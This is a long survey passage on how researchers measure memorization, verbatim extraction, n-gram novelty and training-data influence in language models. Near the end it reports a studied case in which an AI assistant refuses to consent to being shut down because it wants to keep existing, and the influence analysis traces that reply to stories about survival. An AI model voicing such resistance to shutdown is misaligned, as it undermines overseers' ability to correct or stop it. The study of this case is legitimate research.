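A match of nine thousand consecutive words leaves little doubt that the model memorized the text, but a match of ten tokens could easily be a good guess. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how to distinguish memorization from guessing with a matched comparison.

In a deliberately absurd first test, a chat version of OLMo 2 32B was asked to repeat a passage printed in the prompt. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never seen. The model was copying from the prompt, so the first figure alone is not evidence of memorization.

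A proper test needs controls, which are texts from outside the training corpus that otherwise resemble the texts under test. For Wikipedia, the researchers took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ended, and used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. They scored every passage the same way, for example by the probability of its suffix.

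The researchers use the scores of the 5,000 controls to set the threshold. If they accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that they wrongly count one unseen passage in a thousand as memorized, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. A passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than that.

This works because an unseen passage of the same kind should behave like one more control. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 positions in a ranking with the 5,000 control scores. It beats the fifth-highest control only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds however the scores are distributed, provided that the controls resemble the tested passages and the model has not seen the controls.

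The standard test has only two scores, match and no match, so researchers can't choose the false-positive rate. They can only measure it:

| Length of the suffix | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive floor from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model completed 377 training passages (7.54%) and 91 controls. The floor is (91 + 1)/5,001, or 1.84%, because the formula counts the passage under test along with the controls. The model's success rate on text it has never seen therefore accounts for about 24% of the apparent extraction (1.84/7.54). A study without controls would have counted all 7.54% as memorization.

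At 50 tokens, the model completed 37 training passages (0.74%) and one control (0.04%). That control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the true rate for unseen text is probably below 0.04%. Nearly all of the 0.74% is therefore evidence of memorization.

Long suffixes revealed more memorization than short ones once false positives were controlled, despite the larger percentage for short suffixes. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated the comparison using probabilities, with the false-positive rate set to about 0.1% for both lengths. Unseen 10-token suffixes are often so predictable that a training passage had to reach a probability of 95% to count as memorized. The threshold for 50-token suffixes was about 0.0009%. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers found memorization in 1.06% of passages with 10-token suffixes and 2.64% with 50-token suffixes.

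If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages, the threshold will be too low and the test will overestimate memorization. Training text in the controls makes the threshold too high, so the test misses some memorization. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, and removing them raised the measured rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

Larger models predict all text better, so in the early results they might have completed more training passages without having memorized more. Matched controls remove this advantage, because the threshold rises with a model's general ability. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate of memorization still rose with model size, from 7.62% for the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters to 9.08% for the 13-billion model and 11.38% for the 32-billion model. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the two larger models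 both had a memorization rate of about 3.7%.

Some striking claims about recovered text still rest on weak tests. One 2026 study reported that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of texts, lets users recover large parts of copyrighted books. It counted every match of five or more consecutive words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that such matches are far too short, that the prompts may have given away some of the words, and that the study had no controls. These objections mean that nobody can tell how much of the reported recall is real, though fine-tuning may still have an effect.

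Even a prompt shorter than the text it produces does not prove that the text was in the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a program to search for such prompts for Llama 2 13B. It found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The second prompt contained several words of the remark.

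### Memorized but out of reach

Testing a single book requires a different comparison, because there is no population of passages to sample from. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*, which was not. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up.

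The researchers first had to remove old text from the control books, because one famous quotation could have pushed the threshold close to 1. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely seen.

For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was a probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage, or about 38% per token. Llama gave no passage of Brown's new prose a probability above this threshold. Passages above it covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

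Sampling could not realistically recover most of that text. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers set 100,000 tries as a realistic limit, so a passage would need a probability of about 0.003%, or 81% per token. Within that limit, 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word, and 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ.

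The 68.5% figure is an estimate of how much of the book has left a detectable trace in the weights, and the 12.3% figure is an estimate of how much a determined user could recover by repeated sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose using the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes both tests.

The higher figure is less certain than the Wikipedia results. It has no false-positive rate because its threshold was the best score in one control book, and another book might have set a different one. When the researchers required a probability 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the novel still qualified. In Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, by contrast, only one passage scored above its threshold.

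### Completing text that was never in the corpus

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. If a model can complete a text word for word without being trained on it, a completion does not prove that the text was in the corpus. Morris and colleagues, whose capacity measurements the previous section described, have also questioned extraction as evidence of memorization for the same reason.

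The objection comes from an experiment in which researchers find passages that a model completes exactly, delete every exact copy from the training data, and train a new model on what remains. They then check whether the new model can still complete the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of this experiment with a small OLMo model, in which the researchers removed 1,000 passages. Many of the passages that the original model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

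Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found texts that models could still complete, some even when the filter worked on sequences as short as five tokens. One prompt was "Friday, December 19 Saturday, December 20 Sunday," and the model continued with the following dates. For other prompts, the model had to supply the rest of the alphabet, the next parts of a numbered series, or the terms of office of the early American presidents.

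Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that deleting exact copies of a text leaves near-duplicates behind. A licence may appear thousands of times with a different year or line break. If the corpus still contains those versions, the model has in effect been trained on the text, and completing it is a sign of memorisation. The same applies to well-known passages from the US Constitution, another of the examples. The researchers would count a text as unseen only if the corpus contains nothing within a set number of changes from it.

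This is a good answer for licences and famous quotations. It is less convincing for the calendar, because a model that has learned how dates follow one another can continue the list even if the corpus contains no near-duplicate. A matched comparison works wherever that ability came from, because a model that can count days will do as well on a calendar from outside the corpus. The threshold therefore rises, and the test does not count the calendar as memorized.

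The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats a single exact match as proof, and fails against a match that clearly beats suitable controls.

### What recovery leaves out

A failed extraction does not show that a text is absent from the weights. The model might produce it after a longer prompt or from a different starting point in the same book. Most tests also use each prefix without any surrounding text, as *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) points out. The paper adds that the average rate of extraction can fall while some passages remain just as easy to recover.

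Extraction rates are also weak evidence of how much a model copies in everyday use. They measure the share of a set of training passages, or of a novel, that can be recovered from the model. This share and the share of the model's answers that is copied can't be calculated from each other. For example, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 91% of *Harry Potter* and still write many business letters without using a sentence from it.

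The prompts are also unusual, since few people type 50 tokens of a novel into a model and ask for the next 50, and fewer do so thousands of times. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues warn that recovering a passage after thousands of attempts is evidence that the model memorized it, but doesn't mean any user is likely to see it.

The billion-token experiment by Nasr and colleagues comes closer to measuring output, because they searched everything the models wrote. GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters generated 50-token sequences from its training data at a rate of 0.22%. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because a model that printed the same licence thousands of times would score highly while revealing very little of its training data. GPT-Neo also wasn't answering questions from users, whose requests affect how much familiar text an answer contains.

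## Comparing ordinary output with the training corpus

To find out how much a model copies when nobody is trying to make it recite training data, researchers search the training corpus for word sequences from the model's ordinary output. The usual measure is n-gram novelty. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and a text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the corpus.

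*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates the measure with letters instead of words. In the example, the corpus contains only "hello" and "world", and the output is "lloyd". One of the output's five letters (y) is new, as are two of its four pairs (oy and yd), two of its three triples, and both of its four-letter sequences. The share of new sequences never falls as they get longer, because any sequence that contains a new piece is itself new.

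### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus from start to finish for every sequence would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, sort it first. Their index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that begins there. For the string "aabaca", the order is

a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca.

Entries that begin with the same text are now next to each other. The first four entries begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. To find an entry, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the target comes earlier or later, and discards the other half. About 43 such steps are enough for a list of 5 trillion entries. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting the occurrences of a sequence of any length took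 less than 20 milliseconds on average.

A single search finds the longest match even when the full sequence does not occur in the string. The sequence "abba", for example, is absent but would be sorted between "abaca" and "aca". One of those two neighbours must share the longest possible beginning with it, which here is "ab". Liu and colleagues' OLMoTrace uses this method at every token of an answer. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens through OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

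Merrill and colleagues' tool, Rusty-DAWG, turns the corpus into an automaton, a network of states joined by arrows that carry tokens. For each token of the output, the program follows an arrow and records the length of the longest run ending at that token that also occurs in the corpus. If no arrow matches, it tries a shorter run. For "lloyd", the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The time per output token does not grow with the corpus, but the index needs 29 bytes per corpus token, about four times as many as a suffix array.

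### Two studies with opposite results

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) had models continue passages from held-out documents. They then used a set of tests called RAVEN to compare how many word sequences in the models' continuations and in the human-written originals were new, meaning absent from the training data. The models produced fewer new short sequences than the human writers did, but at least as many new long ones. Merrill and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with Pythia, a family of open models with a much larger training corpus, and found that the models produced more new short sequences than human writers and fewer new long ones.

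| | McCoy and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 103 million words of Wikipedia for three models, 7.7 billion words of web text for GPT-2 | 334 billion tokens of mixed text (the Pile) |
| Human text for comparison | Held-out documents from the same collection | Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete |
| Choice of next word | Only from the 40 most likely | From all tokens, according to their probability |
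| New two-word or two-token sequences | Models 2–3%, humans 6% (Wikipedia) | Model 8%, humans 5% |
| Long sequences | Models more novel than humans above six words | Model less novel than humans: 93% against 98% at ten tokens |

The choice of human text probably matters most for long sequences. Held-out documents come from the same collection as the training documents, and such collections contain many duplicates. Merrill and colleagues also tried the Pile's own held-out documents as a baseline. A quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% matched it for their full 1,000 tokens. Compared with these documents, Pythia's output looked more original than human text at every length. McCoy and colleagues used held-out documents throughout. Their Wikipedia training set included 159 formulaic articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, so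 some of their human text may well have repeated training text too.

For short sequences, the sampling method offers a good explanation. A model limited to the 40 most likely words at each step will rarely produce an unusual pair of words. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia's choices, its short sequences became less novel than human text, as in the earlier study. With a setting that strongly favoured likely tokens, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%.

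Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the scale of the models and corpora, and their data give this some support. For each token, they measured the length of the longest sequence ending there that also occurred in the corpus. The average was 4.7 tokens for human text. Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters averaged less than that, and all those with a billion or more averaged more, up to 6.2 tokens for the largest. The small models of 2021 may therefore really have repeated fewer long sequences than people do. Because the two studies differed in all these possible causes at once, nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed to the disagreement.

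The later result is the better guide to large models, because its human text was written after the corpus and was unlikely to duplicate it. Even in that result, most long sequences are new, but the exceptions can be very long. GPT-2 several times produced a passage of over 1,000 words that was in its training set, and Pythia reproduced 64 tokens of a software licence that occur about 45,000 times in the Pile.

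### Answers to ordinary requests

People mostly use models further trained as assistants, and they ask for things like letters and explanations. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave 3,696 harmless prompts to 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They measured how much of each answer, by character count, consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appear verbatim in that text, excluding anything the model could have copied from the prompt.

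The average ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations with older models. The true overlap with the training data could be higher, since the models were probably also trained on newer and private texts.

A string of 50 characters is only about eight to ten words long, and some matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

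The human texts used for comparison were stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ended. In each of the three groups, the median text contained no match of 50 characters. The models' median overlap reached 7.5%, and only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only on stories. The human film reviews had an average overlap of more than 7%, largely because of plagiarism. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 reviews that overlapped with the web text by at least 80% and found that 122 copied earlier reviews.

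Models reproduced three to ten times as much text in expository writing, such as tutorials and encyclopedia entries, as in creative writing. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the stories written in response to prompts from one Reddit forum had none. There are fewer natural ways to state a fact than to begin a story, so some of this gap would exist without any memorization.

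To test for memorization more directly, Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles about real events from before and after the end of each model's training data. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that the models had memorized some of the reporting and that roughly half of the overlap came from phrases that fit any news story. The comparison is imperfect because the web text included reports on many of the earlier events but none on the later ones. A journalist writing afresh about an earlier event would also match some of those reports by repeating official titles and quotations.

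A prompt that discouraged copying existing text lowered the average overlap for Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to about 6%. But with that prompt, models still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters.

### Tests on newer models

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested open models against their actual training data, so they didn't need a substitute corpus. One of these models, OLMo 3 32B, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The researchers used a much stricter threshold than Aerni and colleagues, counting only outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens (roughly 150 to 200 characters) from the training data.

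| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 had the highest figure, 41.4%. The researchers inspected 100 of its matches, and 72 were code or coding exercises. Without a prompt, a model produces whatever its training makes most likely, which is often text that recurs across the corpus. But repetition doesn't fully explain the result, because when Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once in the training data, two of the models still reproduced them slightly more often without a prompt than with the opening of a training document.

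These figures also show that the extraction tests in the previous section can miss copied text. Models given the opening of a training document continued it correctly for 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents, and a test that checks only for the expected continuation would miss them.

The models in this study had not been trained as assistants, which could have raised or lowered the rates. The everyday sentences were short, isolated lines written by volunteers, not real requests. The low rates in the first two rows are encouraging for ordinary use, but the study did not measure ordinary use directly.

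For current commercial models, researchers can still test overlap with particular documents. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested several GPT models, including GPT-6-sol, by having them write research papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the models' training data. The researchers looked for runs of 8 and 13 words that each new paper shared with the body of its original, and used an unrelated paper as a control. The new papers overlapped with their originals about as much as with the controls. The matches found included the titles of well-known works and one widely reported table of statistics. The models had not recited the papers they were imitating, although they could have taken wording from elsewhere.

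### Why new sentences are cheap

A high share of new sequences might seem to show that a model has learned something general. A simple template shows why it does not:

The *baker* from *Ghent* sold *eleven* *umbrellas* to a *violinist*.

If the template draws on lists of 1,000 occupations, 1,000 towns, 100 numbers and 1,000 objects, and uses the list of occupations twice, it can produce 1,000 × 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100 trillion sentences. As with the eight-digit sums, even OLMo's corpus could contain only a small fraction of them, in this case less than 5%. A program that fills the slots at random would score close to 100% for sentence-length novelty, with only a few thousand stored words and no knowledge of bakers or umbrellas. Many of its shorter sequences, such as "from Ghent" and "to a", would already appear in the corpus.

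McCoy and colleagues tested whether their models were only putting words into memorized sentence patterns. Using a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, they found that 74% of the sentences from one model had an overall structure that no training sentence had. Those sentences can't have come from whole-sentence templates, but they could have come from smaller templates placed inside each other. For example, changing "a violinist" to "a violinist who had lost her bow" may be enough to give a sentence a new structure. The models reused small pieces of grammatical structure more often than the human writers did. GPT-2 also coined words such as "IKEA-ness", which takes a very narrow rule for adding "-ness" to a name it had never seen with that ending.

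Liu, Min and colleagues tested how well stored sequences can predict text without any such rules. Their predictor finds the longest stretch at the end of the text so far that also occurs in the corpus, and looks up which tokens followed it there. They tested it on human-written documents after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. The predictor gave the correct token a probability above one half in 47% of cases. For more than half of the tokens, the corpus contained only one possible continuation, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time. Human writing therefore contains many short stretches that someone has written before. The predictor was good at finishing common phrases and long names, but poor at recalling facts, which often depend on words further back in the text.

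Exact matching can also miss copies with small changes, as it would with GPT-4's version of the taxi article. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes tests of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

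### Searching for the same meaning

If changing a few words can hide a copy, searching for similar meaning should find more copies. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search to study SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models with public training data, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

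The method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers divided the whole corpus into passages of 512 tokens and stored an embedding for each. For every output, they retrieved the 100 closest passages. They then cut the output and these passages into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, used a slower, more precise program to score how closely the pieces matched, and kept the best score for each piece of the output.

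A raw similarity score is hard to interpret, because any two texts on the same subject resemble each other to some extent. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided it by the median score of human text of the same length and kind that was not in the corpus:

calibrated similarity = score of the model's text / median score of human text

A value of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as new human text is. Higher values mean less novelty.

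The first of their three main findings is that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than exact matching had suggested. In pieces of up to 500 tokens, text that the models wrote without a prompt was closer to the corpus than text they wrote after reading 1,000 tokens of a document. Exact matching would classify nearly all sequences of that length as new. When the models continued a document, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human writers' text, and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel.

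Novelty also varied with the task. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems stayed close to the training data, while rewritten passages and correct answers to general questions were further from it. Davydov and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of ways to write out a correct mathematics solution. A solution can therefore score as unoriginal even if the model worked it out.

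The third finding is that instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, made outputs more novel. Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers so that nonsense would not pass as novel, but their own example raises doubts about this filter. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51, where a lower score means a more novel answer. The reference answer is that the gum passes through. The more novel answer departs from this, yet the researchers treated both as correct. If there are many such cases, some of the added novelty is error.

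Some of the samples were also small, including one of only 40 correct mathematics solutions from one of the SmolLM2 models. Similarity of meaning is weaker evidence of reuse than a shared string of words, because any accurate answer to a common question will resemble other accurate answers, whether the model memorized one or put the answer together from separate facts.

### New wording and creativity

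Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, went further by using overlap with the web to measure linguistic creativity. For each minimum length *L*, they calculate the share of a text's words that are not part of any matching sequence of *L* or more words. Their Creativity Index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths.

A sentence's score depends heavily on the range of minimum match lengths chosen. For example, a ten-word sentence might contain one run of six words that also appears on the web. If a match must be at least five or six words long, four of the ten words are outside any match, so the unmatched share is 0.4. If it must be seven words or longer, there is no match and the share is 1. The average share is 0.6 over lengths from five to seven, but 0.83 over lengths from five to eleven.

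Lu, Sclar and colleagues compared professional writing with text from ChatGPT and other models of the time, using 900 million web documents. They first removed documents that quoted or copied the human texts. Human writing had a higher index than the models' text, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, or 66% on average. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. When the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to about 103%, so some of the models' apparently new phrases were rewordings of existing ones.

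They also found that training on human preferences, a common step in turning a base model into an assistant, lowered the index by 30%. With paraphrases included, the drop was 9%. Davydov and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction after instruction tuning. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of further training, so they don't show whether such training generally makes content more or less original. The first result is better evidence that preference training narrows a model's choice of words than that it makes the content less original.

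Later studies question whether the index measures creativity at all. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested it on pairs of creative and uncreative texts from three fields:

| Texts compared | Average index, creative | Average index, uncreative |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Solutions to practical problems with everyday objects | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Introductions to research papers | 0.71 | 0.71 |

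The index separated creative from uncreative examples only for the stories. The researchers had labelled all the human stories creative and all the model-written ones uncreative, so a measure that merely detected model-written text would have done just as well. Lu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the index mainly reflects variety of vocabulary. Such a measure can miss a creative idea, such as a clever new use for a spoon, when it is described in ordinary words.

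Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked readers to rate 100 human stories and 100 stories by five recent models without telling them who had written each one. The correlation between the Creativity Index and the readers' creativity ratings was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average creativity rating was 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models' stories, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

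Professional writers judged models more harshly. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) hired 26 of them to read passages closely and rate individual expressions. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from *New Yorker* fiction, and two OLMo models wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The writers made 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up with newer models.

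Expressions with new wording were more likely to be rated creative, and a rise of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds. But about 91% of the ratings for expressions in the most novel quarter were not creative. The writers called only about 7% of all expressions original, so they would have rejected most expressions in any group. N-gram novelty is therefore a real but weak signal of creativity.

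The novelty measure also gives low scores to some creative writing. About 8% of the expressions that writers found creative were in the least novel quarter. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which consists of common words in a common order and gets its force from the story around it. At the other extreme, GPT-5 described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". The wording was very unusual, but the writer who rated it thought it did not fit the passage. In the OLMo models' text, more novel expressions were less likely to make sense in context, a pattern that did not appear in human writing.

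The follow-up tested five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for either model as for the human authors, and about as low for the OLMo models. The sample was small, and *New Yorker* fiction is a demanding standard, which may partly explain why readers in Tutone and colleagues' study, who compared models with contributors to an online writing forum, saw no clear difference. Both studies measured readers' impressions of the text, so neither could show whether a model had composed a striking phrase or reproduced it from its training data.

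### What a match can establish

A long match with distinctive text is good evidence that the wording is not new, but short matches often arise by chance, as in the extraction tests. Barmina and colleagues found that even prompts that did not appear in full in the training data shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The documents a search returns may also have little to do with the answer. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the top document OLMoTrace displayed for each answer, the average relevance was 1.82 out of 3. These grades do not measure whether the documents influenced the answers.

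If a search finds no match of a given length, the model did not copy a passage that long word for word from the corpus searched. The text could still be a paraphrase, a filled template or the product of a general rule. Measuring overlap therefore gives a minimum for how much wording a model repeats, but it cannot distinguish recombination from abstraction in the rest. Distinguishing them requires experiments that control the training data or change the problem the model has to solve.

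## Tracing an output to the documents that influenced it

Training-data attribution estimates which training documents made an output more or less likely. Matching text alone does not show that a document had this influence. If a correct answer depends mainly on a few documents that state it, the model is probably recalling it. If it depends on many documents that show how to solve similar problems, the model is more likely to be applying a general method.

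The direct way to test whether a document influenced an output is to remove the document, train the model again and see how the probability of the output changes. Doing this for each of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take as many training runs. Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, estimate this change from a single trained model.

### From a removed example to a score

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the influence formula from this removal test. Suppose a model's weights, θ, give the lowest possible average loss on *n* training examples. Now add a small extra amount, ε, of the loss on one example, *z*:

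θ(ε) = the weights that minimize (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/n is equivalent to removing *z*, because the extra term then cancels *z*'s share of the average. Influence functions avoid retraining by measuring how fast the weights change as ε moves away from 0 and assuming that this rate stays constant down to −1/n.

The rate depends on a gradient and a curvature. The gradient of the loss on *z*, written ∇L(z), lists how steeply that loss rises or falls with each weight. The Hessian, H, is a table of how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes, so it describes the curvature. At the minimum, all slopes of the average loss are zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z), and the weights must move until the curvature cancels it:

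H × (change in θ) + ε∇L(z) = 0

change in θ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they move, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply.

Researchers usually care about one particular output, called the query, rather than the weights themselves. Multiplying the change in the weights by the query's own gradient gives the estimated rise in the query's loss when *z* is absent:

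influence of *z* on the query = (1/n) ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that the output would be less likely without *z*.

A simple example is a model with one weight, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with squared distance as the loss. The best fit is the mean, 5. The loss on 9 is (θ − 9)², so its slope at 5 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the curvature of the average loss is 2. The weight changes at a rate of 8/2 = 4 per unit of ε. Removing 9 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts a move of −4/3, from 5 to about 3.67. The true answer is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The prediction falls short because removing one of three examples also removes a third of the curvature, which the formula doesn't account for. With a million numbers, it would fall short by only about one part in a million.

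Now let the query be the number 10, on which the fitted model has a loss of 25:

| Number removed | Predicted change in the loss on 10 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +13.3 | +24.0 |
| 4 | −3.3 | −4.75 |
| 2 | −10.0 | −12.75 |

The sizes are wrong but the order is right, and researchers mostly use influence scores to put documents in order.

Neural networks don't meet the assumptions behind the formula. Many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Researchers therefore add a constant, called damping, to the curvature so that it can be inverted. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that the formula then estimates only how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one document better while keeping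 its weights and outputs close to their current values. They expect the method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as those behind grokking. This is a serious gap for anyone studying abstraction, because a document could help a general procedure form early in training and still have little measurable effect on the finished model.

### Shortcuts for billions of weights

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers and assumes that the signals entering a layer are statistically independent of the error signals that training sends back to it. With these assumptions, each layer's curvature splits into two much smaller tables, one for its inputs and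 one for its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries, but the two small tables have 17 million between them. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature by measuring how much gradients vary along each direction that the small tables define.

Ranking a whole corpus for one query still requires calculating a gradient for every training document, which takes about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues used each gradient for dozens of queries and searched only a fraction of the corpus.

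Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided repeating this work for new queries by storing a compressed gradient for each of the 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) in an 8-billion-parameter model's training corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient into 65,536 random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserve how similar two gradients are. The resulting index took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also corrects for curvature, and it scales every compressed gradient to the same length because otherwise long, irrelevant passages with large gradients fill the top of the ranking. A further correction gives less weight to what all the queries in a task have in common, because without it many top passages merely resembled the template of the question.

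### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Some training sequences influenced an output far more than others, but the total influence was spread across many sequences. They concluded that typical outputs don't come from directly memorizing a few texts.

In their best-known query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying that it would like to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short phrases with this reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One described Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another described an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing".

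For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence came from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal appears lonely and asks why the crew must leave. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, and a third, from a part of the corpus filtered for shared words, was a dialogue between the body parts of a person with chronic illnesses. These texts share few words with the assistant's reply, but all deal with wanting to stay or survive. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift from shared words to shared ideas in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. They interpret the influence on role-play as a sign of imitation, since the model had been trained on stories about characters who behave this way and the result does not require it to have planned to protect itself. However, the assistant that wrote the reply had further training after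 pretraining, which the influence scores did not cover.

Even in the largest model, a training sequence's influence depended strongly on word order. It was significant only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. If a prompt asks for the capital of Poland, this implies that "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would support the right answer, while "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would have little influence. A model that stored the fact independently of its wording could have learned it from either sentence.

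### Factual questions and reasoning questions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare recall with calculation. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens) from that data and ranked them by influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

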